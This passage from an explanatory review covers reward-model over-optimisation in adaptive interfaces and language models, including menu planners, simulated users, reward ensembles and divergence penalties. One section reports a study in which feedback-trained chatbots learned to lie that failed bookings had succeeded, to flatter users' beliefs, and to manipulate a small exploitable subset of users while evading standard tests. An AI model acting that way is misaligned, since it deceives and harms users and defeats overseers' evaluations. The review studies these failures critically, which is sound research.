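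These figures cover only the first session after the change. Once the student has learned the new order, the surprises stop, and the move saves 0.30 seconds per selection compared with 0.24 for the swap. With a real penalty of 0.6 seconds, the move overtakes the swap in total savings by the third session. A student who visits once a term may never reach a third session, so the best plan also depends on the learning speed assumed in the models. Todi and colleagues simulate this learning by generating new clicks and updating the user's activation whenever the user would see a new menu. They don't report how their results change with the value of T_c.

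The penalty also covers only lost time. A student who finds "Enrol" quickly but dislikes menus that rearrange themselves costs the agent nothing.

### Combining the models and imitating them

Nobody knows in advance which of the three strategies a user will follow, so Todi and colleagues give three ways of combining the predictions. Suppose one change saves 0.3 seconds under serial search and 0.2 under foraging but adds 0.2 under recall, while another saves 0.05 under each.

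The average rule takes the mean of the predictions, which is 0.10 for the first change and 0.05 for the second, so it selects the first. The optimistic rule uses only the prediction for the user strategy that best suits the menu, so it also selects the first change, at 0.3. The conservative rule uses only the lowest prediction, with an extra penalty if it is negative, and selects the second change.

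The conservative rule protects users whose strategy differs from the one the designers had in mind. For instance, it would stop the agent from helping newcomers, who read from the top, at the expense of regular visitors, who rely on memory. It does not protect against errors that all the models share, and these models share the surprise penalty, the careful reading time δ, the click record, and the assumption that only time matters. If the second change is really 0.1 seconds worse than every model predicts, it slows the user by 0.05 seconds, but the rule still approves it because its lowest predicted saving is 0.05 seconds. If a student's needs change when exams begin, all three models' predictions will still reflect the previous month's needs. Ensembles of learned reward models can have the same weakness.

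The models are also slow to run. Planning took an average of 7.9 seconds for sequences of four changes and 39.0 seconds for sequences of ten. Todi and colleagues therefore trained a neural network (a "value network") to estimate the models' predictions directly from the menu and the clicks. With the network, planning took about 7.8 seconds regardless of sequence length.

The network learned from simulated sequences scored by the three models, not from real people's selection times. It approximates models that themselves approximate users, so it can reproduce their errors and add its own. Its mean squared error was 0.149 for serial search but 0.408 for foraging and 0.431 for recall. These figures measure only how closely it matches the models. The agent's search will favour menus that the network overrates.

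### A success rate from the agent's own models

Todi and colleagues first tested the system in simulation. They combined three menu sizes, four random starting menus per size and eight click histories into 96 configurations, each with its own simulated user. The agent had 400 iterations and a horizon of four steps. It succeeded in 92.7% of cases when it used the models directly and in 89.6% when it used the value network, or 89 and 86 of the 96 configurations if each counts once.

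A trial counted as a success if the change improved the predicted selection time, so the agent was judged by the same predictions it was optimising. The result shows that the search works, which isn't trivial with so few iterations, and that replacing the models with the network loses little. But it doesn't show whether the models are right. In the constructed menu, an agent with a penalty of 0.1 seconds would record a success by moving "Enrol" to the top, even if real students lost time. Correcting the penalty could lower the success rate, because fewer changes would seem worthwhile.

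The 2024 prototype by Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues, which preceded the course website, has the same problem. Its engagement predictor and simulated preferences supplied both the reward in training and the scores in testing. The agents were tested only in simulation, so no user saw the pages they chose.

The scores are even harder to interpret because the agents received an extra point in training for finishing within four steps. The ordinary reward for a step is at most 1, so the bonus is at least as large as the reward for the best possible page. In test runs, agents at every setting scored above 1.5, which Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues describe as good. If the bonus also applied in those runs, much of that score may reflect a quick finish, and the bonus may also help explain why the agents at σ = 0.5 and 0.75, which needed four to five steps in training, had lower and less stable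 scores. The researchers acknowledge that the framework still needs real-world validation.

### The menus with 18 people

Todi and colleagues also measured selection times with 18 participants. Each participant used three kinds of menu: a static one, one that moved frequently clicked items to the top, and one that the planning agent rearranged. In each trial, an item's name appeared on the screen and the participant had to find and click that item. Participants used two menus of each kind and completed three blocks of 20 selections per menu, for a total of 6,480 selections. The adaptive menus changed only between blocks, so adaptation could not help in the first block.

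| Menu | Mean selection time |
|---|---|
| Planned by the agent | 2,162 ms |
| Static | 2,283 ms |
| Sorted by frequency | 2,298 ms |

The planned menus were about 5% faster than the static ones and 6% faster than the frequency-sorted ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The frequency-sorted menus were no faster than the static ones. Their top items were quick to select, but other items became hard to find. Selecting an item below the top three took 2,799 ms in the frequency-sorted menus and 2,454 ms in the planned ones.

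The measured times are much better evidence than the simulated success rate, because they don't depend on the value of T_c. In this setting, at least, maximising the predicted saving produced a real one. It also matters that the rule based only on clicks failed where the planner succeeded, because the planner's models account for how moving menu items slows users down.

The gain is small, however, and the comparison favoured the planner, because the static menus listed their items in random order, while a designer would normally have grouped them. One participant complained that the static items "were not intuitively grouped", which is one of the faults the planner can repair. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the planner can improve an already well-designed menu. Todi and colleagues also don't compare the predicted savings with the measured ones, so it is unclear how far the predictions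 for the chosen adaptations overstated the benefit.

The study's evidence about participants' experience comes from open-ended interviews, not satisfaction ratings. Fifteen participants noticed the changes in the frequency-sorted menus, but only two worked out how the menus were changing. Participants found the reordering confusing and said it kept them from remembering where items were. They were more positive about the planned menus, where they noticed the grouping improve and said it helped them. These comments are consistent with the selection times, but they don't show how much more people liked the planned menus, or whether participants who were no faster with them liked them at all.

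### A simulated user that learns

In *MARLUI*, Langerak, Christen and colleagues (2022) object that predictive models usually describe how people use interfaces that don't adapt. Once the interface starts to change, people change their behaviour too, and the models may no longer apply. They instead train two agents together. A user agent learns by trial and error to complete a task, and an interface agent learns to help it.

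The user agent has two levels. The upper one decides which item to select next, and the lower one moves a simulated hand, with movement times from an equation for aimed movements. The user agent's reward is:

$$R = \alpha E - (1-\alpha)(T_D + T_M) + S$$

E is minus the fraction of the task that is still wrong, T_D is the predicted time for searching and deciding, T_M is the predicted time for the movement, and S is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The weight α balances accuracy against speed. The interface agent gets the same reward, but it has to infer the user agent's goal from the selections that agent makes.

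In the main task, the user dresses a virtual reality character to match a target, with three choices each for shoes, shirt, glasses, backpack and dance. A toolbar shows three items at a time. In the static version, each page shows the three choices for one attribute. In the adaptive version, the interface agent fills the toolbar with the items it predicts the user will need next.

Twelve people then took the place of the user agent. They needed 4.23 actions per task with the adaptive toolbar and 6.19 with the static one, but the tasks took about the same time (12.76 and 12.6 seconds). Each action therefore took about 3.0 seconds with the adaptive toolbar and 2.0 with the static one.

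Langerak and colleagues suggest that people got used to the static toolbar's fixed order. Their user model doesn't include this familiarity, and the reward doesn't encourage it. The explanation is plausible, although they didn't test it. If it is right, the interface agent optimised for a simulated user who found a rearranged toolbar easier to read than people did, which is the same error as in the constructed menu with the low surprise penalty. Todi and colleagues' menu planner models familiarity and did save people time, which fits this explanation, but the tasks and static baselines were too different for a direct comparison.

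Langerak and colleagues also compared their toolbar with two prediction methods trained on more than 3,000 logged interactions from six other people. The better of these, a Bayes classifier, needed 4.12 actions and 11.80 seconds. The differences from the MARLUI toolbar were not significant, so Langerak and colleagues describe their method as on a par with those trained on real data, but a study of twelve people could easily miss a one-second difference. The abstract of the published version, *MARLUI* (2024), can be read as claiming fewer actions than methods trained on real data, but in the preprint the only significant saving in actions was over the static toolbar.

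For three further applications, Langerak and colleagues report results only for the simulated user. On an adaptive keypad, for example, the simulated user entered a price in 4.0 seconds instead of 4.9, or 18% less time. A large reduction in clicks saved people no time on the toolbar, so it would be unwise to expect the keypad to save them 18%.

### Language models as users and judges

Equations for menu search do not apply to a trip planner or a news page. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, as a more general substitute. Given an invented profile, a language model can simulate a user clicking through a site or choosing between designs. It can also score an interface from its code or a screenshot.

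Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, compared users simulated by language models with real ones. They used 29 preference tests that different organisations had already run. Across 78 tasks, 2,073 people had chosen between designs, including app screens, layouts, notifications and illustrations. The researchers gave the models the same images and questions, along with a description of the audience's age, education, personality and other characteristics.

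With GPT 4.1, the simulated users' favourite design matched the real users' favourite in 53% of tasks. With the newer GPT 5.2, it matched in 65%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The distributions of simulated and real votes differed significantly in 44% of tasks with GPT 4.1 and 38% with GPT 5.2. More detailed profiles and different settings made little difference. The simulated votes were usually more evenly spread than the real ones, so they tended to hide clear favourites.

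The first-choice figure matters most for an agent that takes the top design and discards the rest. Such an agent, guided by GPT 4.1, would have missed the real users' favourite in nearly half the tasks. Some of these misses were probably minor, because with about 70 people per test the real favourite may have won by only a few votes. The number of designs also varied between tasks, so there is no single chance level to compare with. All three authors are affiliated with UXtweak, the company whose platform ran the tests with people, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

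Simulated users seem to do better at predicting which of two versions will win. In *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, Benomar and Perelli (2026) built profiles from real behavioural records at Amazon and used them to predict the outcomes of 40 A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Depending on the metric, 75% to 80% of the predictions had the right direction, compared with about 50% for guessing. Such predictions could save time by screening out weak ideas before a real test. But if the metric is a proxy such as clicks, even a simulation that predicts it perfectly will reproduce its faults.

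Many researchers see simulated users mainly as a way to rehearse a study. *UXAgent* (2025) sends language-model users through websites so that researchers can improve a usability study before they run it. Researchers who tried it said that the simulated data were "not like real humans" but still very helpful for this purpose. Rehearsing a study requires much less of simulated users than supplying a reward would.

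Agreement with people is also an incomplete test of a judge. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a judge based on GPT 5.4 reached a kappa of 0.484, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT 5.5 raised this to 0.591, compared with 0.724 between people, so newer models may well close the gap. On other tasks, people agree much less. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), 17 people with a background in design compared versions of websites, and their agreement was only 0.308 on a similar scale. A judge can also agree well with people on average but badly overrate a few interfaces, as in the example with 1% faulty pages.

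*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes an interface generator that learns from a language-model judge. The judge may give a high score to a form that looks right but can't submit the values the user wants, so the designers audit it. A simulated user fills in the form, another program carries out the request, and the auditor compares the outcome with the judge's score. The designers then use the mismatches to revise the reward. This makes the evaluation less circular, because whether a booking ends up in the database doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. But the simulated user is still a program, so the audit would miss a form that confuses only people.

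## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Designers can't tell from the logs of a live interface when the predicted score and the user's actual experience begin to diverge. To measure the gap, researchers have replaced the user with a large reward model whose scores count as the true reward by definition. This model compares pairs of outputs, a smaller reward model learns from the comparisons, and an agent maximises the smaller model's score. The large model also scores the agent's outputs, so researchers can plot both scores as optimisation continues.

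The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who applied it to language models that answer written requests. Their judge had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the reward models trained on its comparisons had between 3 million and 3 billion. The judge made 100,000 comparisons, far more than the researchers could easily have paid people to make.

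### How far the agent has moved

Gao and colleagues optimised the answers in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest predicted score, much as an agent might pick the best-scoring page out of 500. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the distance from the starting policy, d, which is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

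$$d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The true score, set to zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both formulas, α measures how quickly the true score rises with distance, and β measures how quickly the gains diminish. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the agent moves towards answers unlike any the reward model was trained on.

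The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2βd, so the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). At twice that distance, it is back to zero. The table gives constructed values for two reward models, both with α = 1.

| Answers compared | d² | True score, β = 0.2 | True score, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
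| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | 0.16 |

With the better reward model, the true reward peaks at about 1,400 answers and loses little of its gain by 60,000. With the worse one, it peaks at 43 answers and has lost four fifths of its gain by 60,000. A designer who knew only the predicted scores would have no reason to stop at either peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still held. This is stronger evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the results. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

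Distances from the starting policy are not comparable between the two methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further for the same improvement, partly because some changes to a policy affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the predicted score instead, the two methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

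Larger reward models postponed the decline. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters in the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every size, and only β fell. Larger agents did not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

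More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't raise the true score, while four times as much new data raised it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

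$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

Whichever of the two quantities is smaller limits the gain, so further optimisation doesn't help when there are few comparisons, and further comparisons don't help when there is little optimisation. The formula assumes that the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed. It gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't describe the fall that follows over-optimisation.

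To test the part about data, Aouad and colleagues used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with each reward model. For the smallest reward models, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M explained only 57%.

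Returns therefore diminish very quickly. If gains were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise them by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues also recommend letting K grow with the logarithm of M. For best-of-n, the divergence is close to ln n, so under this rule the number of candidates worth searching grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

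These results refine the 2022 curves. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested their formula with human preferences, or with an agent that learns from the reward instead of choosing among finished answers.

### Combining several reward models

If each reward model has its own errors, one may overrate a page that the others do not. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest (worst-case scoring), or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean to penalise disagreement.

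A constructed example shows the difference. One page is faulty, and one of the five models badly overrates it. The other page is sound.

| Page | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 8, 0, 0, −1, −1 | 1.2 | −1.0 | −4.7 |
| Sound | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

An agent that maximises the mean picks the faulty page. The other two rules pick the sound one.

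Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the judge's labels to make their test more realistic, since human raters often disagree at about that rate. With best-of-n on up to 12,500 answers, the worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean still over-optimised on the noisy labels. The final true score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and about 30% higher when they were clean.

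Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty on KL divergence. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the true score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons made by people. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary text, but their scores differed on the answers that optimisation favoured. Models pretrained from different random seeds ranked a different answer first out of 16 more than half the time.

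Ensembles helped most when their members had not shared their early training. On one summarisation task, as judged by a larger model, best-of-n beat the starting policy on 85.3% of requests with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their early training, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't.

But all members of the ensemble shared some errors. After reinforcement learning on a helpfulness reward, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. No way of combining the scores prevents these errors, because there is no disagreement to penalise. If all five models in the constructed example gave the faulty page an 8, its lowest score would also be 8.

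Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, and the one trained on the same comparisons as the reward models detected less over-optimisation. Judges that share a reward model's training data probably share some of its mistakes, so the curves in this kind of experiment may look better than they would with human judges.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) criticises their memory use and computing time. The review of earlier methods in *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of their parameters, and single models made by averaging the parameters of several. Sharing parameters saves resources, but judging by Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence, it may also remove the diversity that makes an ensemble useful.

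### Staying close to a trusted policy

Another remedy is to keep the agent near behaviour that designers already trust, such as the website without adaptation. Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence from the agent's starting behaviour worked no better than stopping training early. The agent stopped moving away from that behaviour sooner, but its true score at any given distance was the same. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

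*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, suggests a different penalty, based on the states the agent reaches as well as the actions it takes. This matters when small changes accumulate. For example, if an agent treating a simulated diabetes patient gives slightly less insulin at each step, its doses stay close to the trusted policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

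The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent does things that the trusted policy almost never does. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the trusted policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where each gain is in standard deviations of its own reward under the trusted policy.

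Suppose a website shows pages at random, their predicted scores are normally distributed, and r = 0.9. If an agent shows only the better-scoring half of the pages, χ² is 1 and the guaranteed gain is 0.40. The guaranteed gain is 0.57 for the top quarter and 0.50 for the top tenth. For the top hundredth the bound is below zero, so the agent might do worse than showing pages at random. With r = 0.5, the formula guarantees no gain for any of these choices. For session length, which correlated even more weakly with engagement scores among the *Click* viewers, the bound would be even lower. Users may well benefit anyway, but the designers couldn't rely on it.

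Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. The unrestricted agent learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept the motorway traffic moving but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
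|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Maximising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every experiment. Penalising actions alone prevented the disaster but gave no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose simulations. The χ² penalty improved on the trusted policy each time, achieving about 86% of the possible gain in glucose control but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy left out the political damage restrictions cause. Limiting how far an agent moves from the trusted policy can stop it from exploiting such an omission, but doesn't give it the missing information.

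The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and designers of a real interface couldn't choose it that way. The table has no entry for a chatbot trained on the judge's own scores. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train one because they found that enough optimisation could exploit the judge as well, which is a warning about the whole method.

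### Fresh labels on the agent's own outputs

An ensemble or a penalty works with the comparisons that designers already have. They can also correct the reward model with new comparisons of whatever the agent currently produces. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If the agent covers the same total distance in k stages, with a new reward model for each, the true score should rise by

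$$\beta\, d \ln k$$

Two stages give a bonus of 0.69βd, three give 1.10βd and four give 1.39βd, so each added stage contributes less. The bonus doesn't affect errors captured by α, such as regressional error.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a simulated judge. In each round, the judge compared pairs of the current agent's answers to 1,000 requests. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons, then trained the agent on the new reward. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at large KL divergences when the agent restarted from its original policy each round.

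Keeping the comparisons from every round gave the best results. It also gave the reward model more data, but that wasn't the only cause of the improvement, because reward models trained only on the latest comparisons improved substantially too. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

The agent's starting point in each round also mattered. An agent that continued from its last policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score that did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Long optimisation had made its answers less varied, so it had fewer alternatives to learn from. For an interface, this suggests returning to the original page after correcting the reward, instead of repairing the page that the old reward distorted.

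Wolf and colleagues' judge answered every question consistently, whereas people may tire, change their minds or skip questions. Each round with people would also take time and money. The experiment shows that new comparisons can largely correct a reward model when the answers are reliable. It does not show how many reliable answers a group of students would give.

### When the agent can change the answers

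In all of these experiments, the judge stays the same whatever the agent does, but a real user can change. Someone who sees the same kind of content every day may come to want more of it, and an agent that plans ahead can get more reward by causing this change.

In a constructed example, a recommender serves a user who prefers in-depth articles. These earn a predicted engagement of 0.6 per visit, and sensational articles earn 0.5. After five visits of sensational articles, the user's taste shifts and sensational articles earn 0.9. Over 20 visits, in-depth articles earn 12 in total, while sensational ones earn 5 × 0.5 + 15 × 0.9 = 16. An agent that plans five visits ahead leaves the user's taste alone, but one that plans seven or more visits ahead gets a higher total by changing it.

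Whether this harms the user depends on which preferences count. If the user originally valued a sensational article at 0.2, the 20 visits are worth 4 by the original preferences and 16 by the new ones. Recording both totals in a simulation doesn't determine which is the true reward.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that recommenders can develop this kind of incentive. For their own experiments, the researchers trained chatbots on thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback. A language model played the users, who asked for emotional support, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision, or opinions on politics. The researchers deliberately made some of this feedback easy to exploit. In the booking task, for example, the tool failed, but the user couldn't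 see this and tended to react badly when told.

Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that bookings had succeeded. In the other tasks it learned to encourage harmful choices or to agree with whatever the user believed. Most of this behaviour exploited users without changing them. The advice task is closer to the recommender example, because the chatbot's reply influenced what users did next, which affected their later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setup was unrealistic.

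The experiments in which only some users gave exploitable feedback are more relevant to interfaces. In the emotional-support task, with 2% of such users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved badly only with them. This kind of harm barely changes the average. If 2% of users each lose 5 points and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only 0.1. Standard tests for toxicity and excessive agreement found no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% exploitable users.

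The remedies worked only in part. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

These experiments show what optimisation can find when such users exist, but they don't measure how many there are. No real people took part, partly for ethical reasons. Williams and colleagues also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, expecting more manipulation, but training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The recommender example, in which a longer horizon lets manipulation increase the reward, is therefore still plausible, but this study doesn't support it.

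### From written answers to interfaces

An agent adapting an interface has fewer options than a language model, but the number multiplies when it makes several changes in sequence. If N options are equally likely at the start, always picking one of them gives a KL divergence of ln N. This is 4.5 for the 2024 prototype's 90 designs, 7.9 for its 2,744 sequences of three changes, and 10.6 for sequences of four. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test reached a KL divergence of about 10. The prototype's sequences all end in one of the same 90 designs, so there are fewer final pages to exploit than the number of sequences suggests, although the user also experiences the changes along the way.

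Todi and colleagues' largest search had at least 60 billion possible sequences, so ln N is about 25. But if their planner's 400 iterations were like 400 independent draws, the divergence would be only about 5. The amount of search therefore limits over-optimisation more than the number of possible menus does, and a faster computer could remove that limit without changing the reward.

These figures can't be used to predict where an interface's true score would peak, because α and β depend on the reward model and the task. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons doesn't carry over directly either, because a reward model for 90 designs has much less to learn than one for all written answers. However, the prototype's predictor is based on 25 shoppers, which is still very few.

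The results on distance limits carry over more readily to adaptive interfaces. A chatbot that gives one answer to one request has no later states to reach, so limiting its actions is equivalent to limiting its states. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues describe interface adaptation as planning a sequence of changes over a long horizon, which is more like glucose control. An agent that makes one modest change per visit could stay close to a trusted policy at every step and still produce an unrecognisable page. Limiting the page's total drift from the original would address this more directly than limiting each change.

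The evaluations of the menu planner and the 2024 prototype don't include an over-optimisation curve. Researchers could easily produce a first one in simulation by giving the planner a surprise penalty of 0.1 seconds and the judge a penalty of 0.6 seconds, then plotting both scores after 10, 100 and 1,000 planner iterations. Langerak and colleagues point out that users, unlike a fixed judge, change their behaviour when an interface adapts, so researchers could then show people the menus from each stage.

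## Laboratory experiments: does human feedback improve an adaptive interface?

A group at the Universitat Politècnica de València has twice tested human feedback in adaptive interfaces with real users. In both experiments, an agent maximised predicted engagement, adjusted by people's stated preferences. The first experiment found no significant difference between adaptive interfaces and a fixed one. In the second, each participant had a personal agent, and questionnaire scores for satisfaction and engagement were higher when the interface adapted.

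### A plan with three conditions

Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues published the plan for the first experiment in 2023 as a registered report, in which researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data. They planned to compare a fixed version of an application, one in which an agent maximised predicted engagement alone, and one in which the agent's reward also included human feedback. Each participant would use all three versions, each in a different application.

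| Group | Trip planner (first) | Sports shop (second) | Course website (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Prediction only | Prediction and feedback |
| 2 | Fixed | Prediction and feedback | Prediction only |
| 3 | Prediction only | Fixed | Prediction and feedback |
| 4 | Prediction only | Prediction and feedback | Fixed |
| 5 | Prediction and feedback | Fixed | Prediction only |
| 6 | Prediction and feedback | Prediction only | Fixed |

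This crossover design compares each person's scores with their own scores under other conditions, so a tendency to give high marks to everything isn't mistaken for an effect of the interface. Each version also appears in each application for two of the six groups, so an unusually pleasant application wouldn't favour any version. Everyone uses the applications in the same order, so lower scores for the course website could mean either that people liked it less or that they were tired by the third session. This doesn't affect the comparison between versions.

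The researchers chose not to predict which condition would perform best, because adaptation can be based on a wrong estimate of what a user needs, interrupt the user, or happen without warning or explanation. They also doubted that people would necessarily make good trainers, since the best sequence of changes is not obvious to a human either.

Only one of the plan's five hypotheses compares the two rewards directly. It concerns engagement, measured by the predictive models' output, which the agents are trained to maximise. This puts feedback at a disadvantage, because with enough training, an agent that maximises the prediction alone can't score lower than one that also uses feedback. Suppose a student's predicted engagement is 0.7 for page A and 0.6 for page B, and their preference scores are 0.3 for A and 0.9 for B. An agent that uses only the prediction picks A. An agent that weights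 the two scores equally picks B, by 0.75 to 0.50. The student gets a page that suits them much better, but measured engagement is 0.1 lower.

The other four hypotheses compare each adaptive version with the fixed one, using the User Engagement Scale and the Questionnaire for User Interaction Satisfaction. These are much better measures, but the comparisons don't test whether feedback helps. If differences had to exceed 0.23 points to be significant, an improvement of 0.25 with feedback would be significant and one of 0.20 without it would not, although feedback had added only 0.05. Testing the effect of feedback requires comparing the two adaptive versions with each other on the questionnaires. The planned data would have allowed this, because participants were to fill in both questionnaires after every session.

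The researchers also planned to check the engagement predictor by comparing its output with participants' answers to the engagement questionnaire. This could show whether the predictor still works on pages that an agent chose because the predictor scored them highly, which is where the optimizer's curse and extremal Goodhart would make it fail.

### One person's taste for everyone

Gaspar-Figueiredo, Fernández-Diego and colleagues (2025) published the completed experiment in *A comparative study on reward models for user interface adaptation*. The human feedback came from the experimenter rather than the participants, and the same preference model was used for everyone. In a later account of the experiment, they report no significant difference between the adaptive and fixed interfaces. They still see a hint that feedback could improve satisfaction and engagement, and suggest that the experimenter's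 preferences did not represent those of the participants.

That explanation is plausible. Suppose 60% of students prefer a dark theme and 40% a light one, and that a student's satisfaction rises by 0.5 points with the preferred theme and falls by 0.5 with the other. An experimenter who likes dark themes would train an agent that helps 60% of the students and annoys the rest, for an average gain of only 0.1. If each student's own feedback trained their agent, all students would gain 0.5. Detecting an effect one fifth as large takes about 25 times as many participants, even before allowing for the extra variation between pleased and annoyed students. Shared feedback could therefore affect individuals considerably without producing a statistically significant average effect.

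A null result could also reflect too few participants. The 2023 plan called for enough people to detect a medium effect, which by convention is half a standard deviation. If that means the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores, about 34 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting it. With the same number of participants, the experiment would miss a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations about four times in five. An experiment that only just met its target could therefore test for a medium benefit reasonably well, but if it found none, feedback might still have a small benefit.

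### Each student's own agent

The second experiment, also published in 2025, replaced the experimenter's feedback with the participants' own. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 33 master's students in computer science, 15 of whom worked as software developers. The experiment used the course website and the trip planner, and had three stages.

In the first stage, students compared pairs of clips and chose the one they preferred for its usability and looks. The experimenter had prepared 64 clips, 32 for each application, that lasted about four seconds each.

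Comparing every pair within each of the two sets of 32 clips would take 992 choices per student. The software instead sorted the clips with a data structure called a red-black tree. The student compares a new clip with one near the middle of those already ranked, then with one near the middle of the better or worse half, and so on. With 31 clips ranked, about five choices are enough to place the next. The 33 students made 8,356 choices, an average of 253 each. That is close to the theoretical minimum of about 235 for sorting two separate lists of 32, so students probably ranked each application's clips separately.

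The saving depends on consistent answers. If a student is distracted and picks the wrong clip early on, the new clip goes into the wrong half, and the software never asks about the other half. Even with this method, watching 253 pairs of four-second clips once takes about 34 minutes, and few visitors to a real website would spend that long giving feedback before using it.

In the second stage, the researchers trained an agent for each student. The main part of its reward was the engagement predicted by the model built on shopping sessions, and the network trained on the student's rankings modified that score. The paper gives no formula for combining the two, although a good deal depends on it. Suppose page A has a predicted engagement of 0.8 and a preference score of 0.2, while page B has 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent adds the preference score multiplied by a weight w, it chooses B only when

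$$0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.2w,$$

which means when w is above about 0.29. Below that, the student's opinion changes the reward but not the choice of page. Feedback can therefore be anything from a tie-breaker to the deciding factor, and a description of the reward as combining predictions with human preferences doesn't reveal which.

The learning method, GA3C, trains an actor, which chooses the next change, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. GA3C adjusts both using the difference between the expected and actual reward. Each agent trained for nearly 4,000 steps for every choice its student had made.

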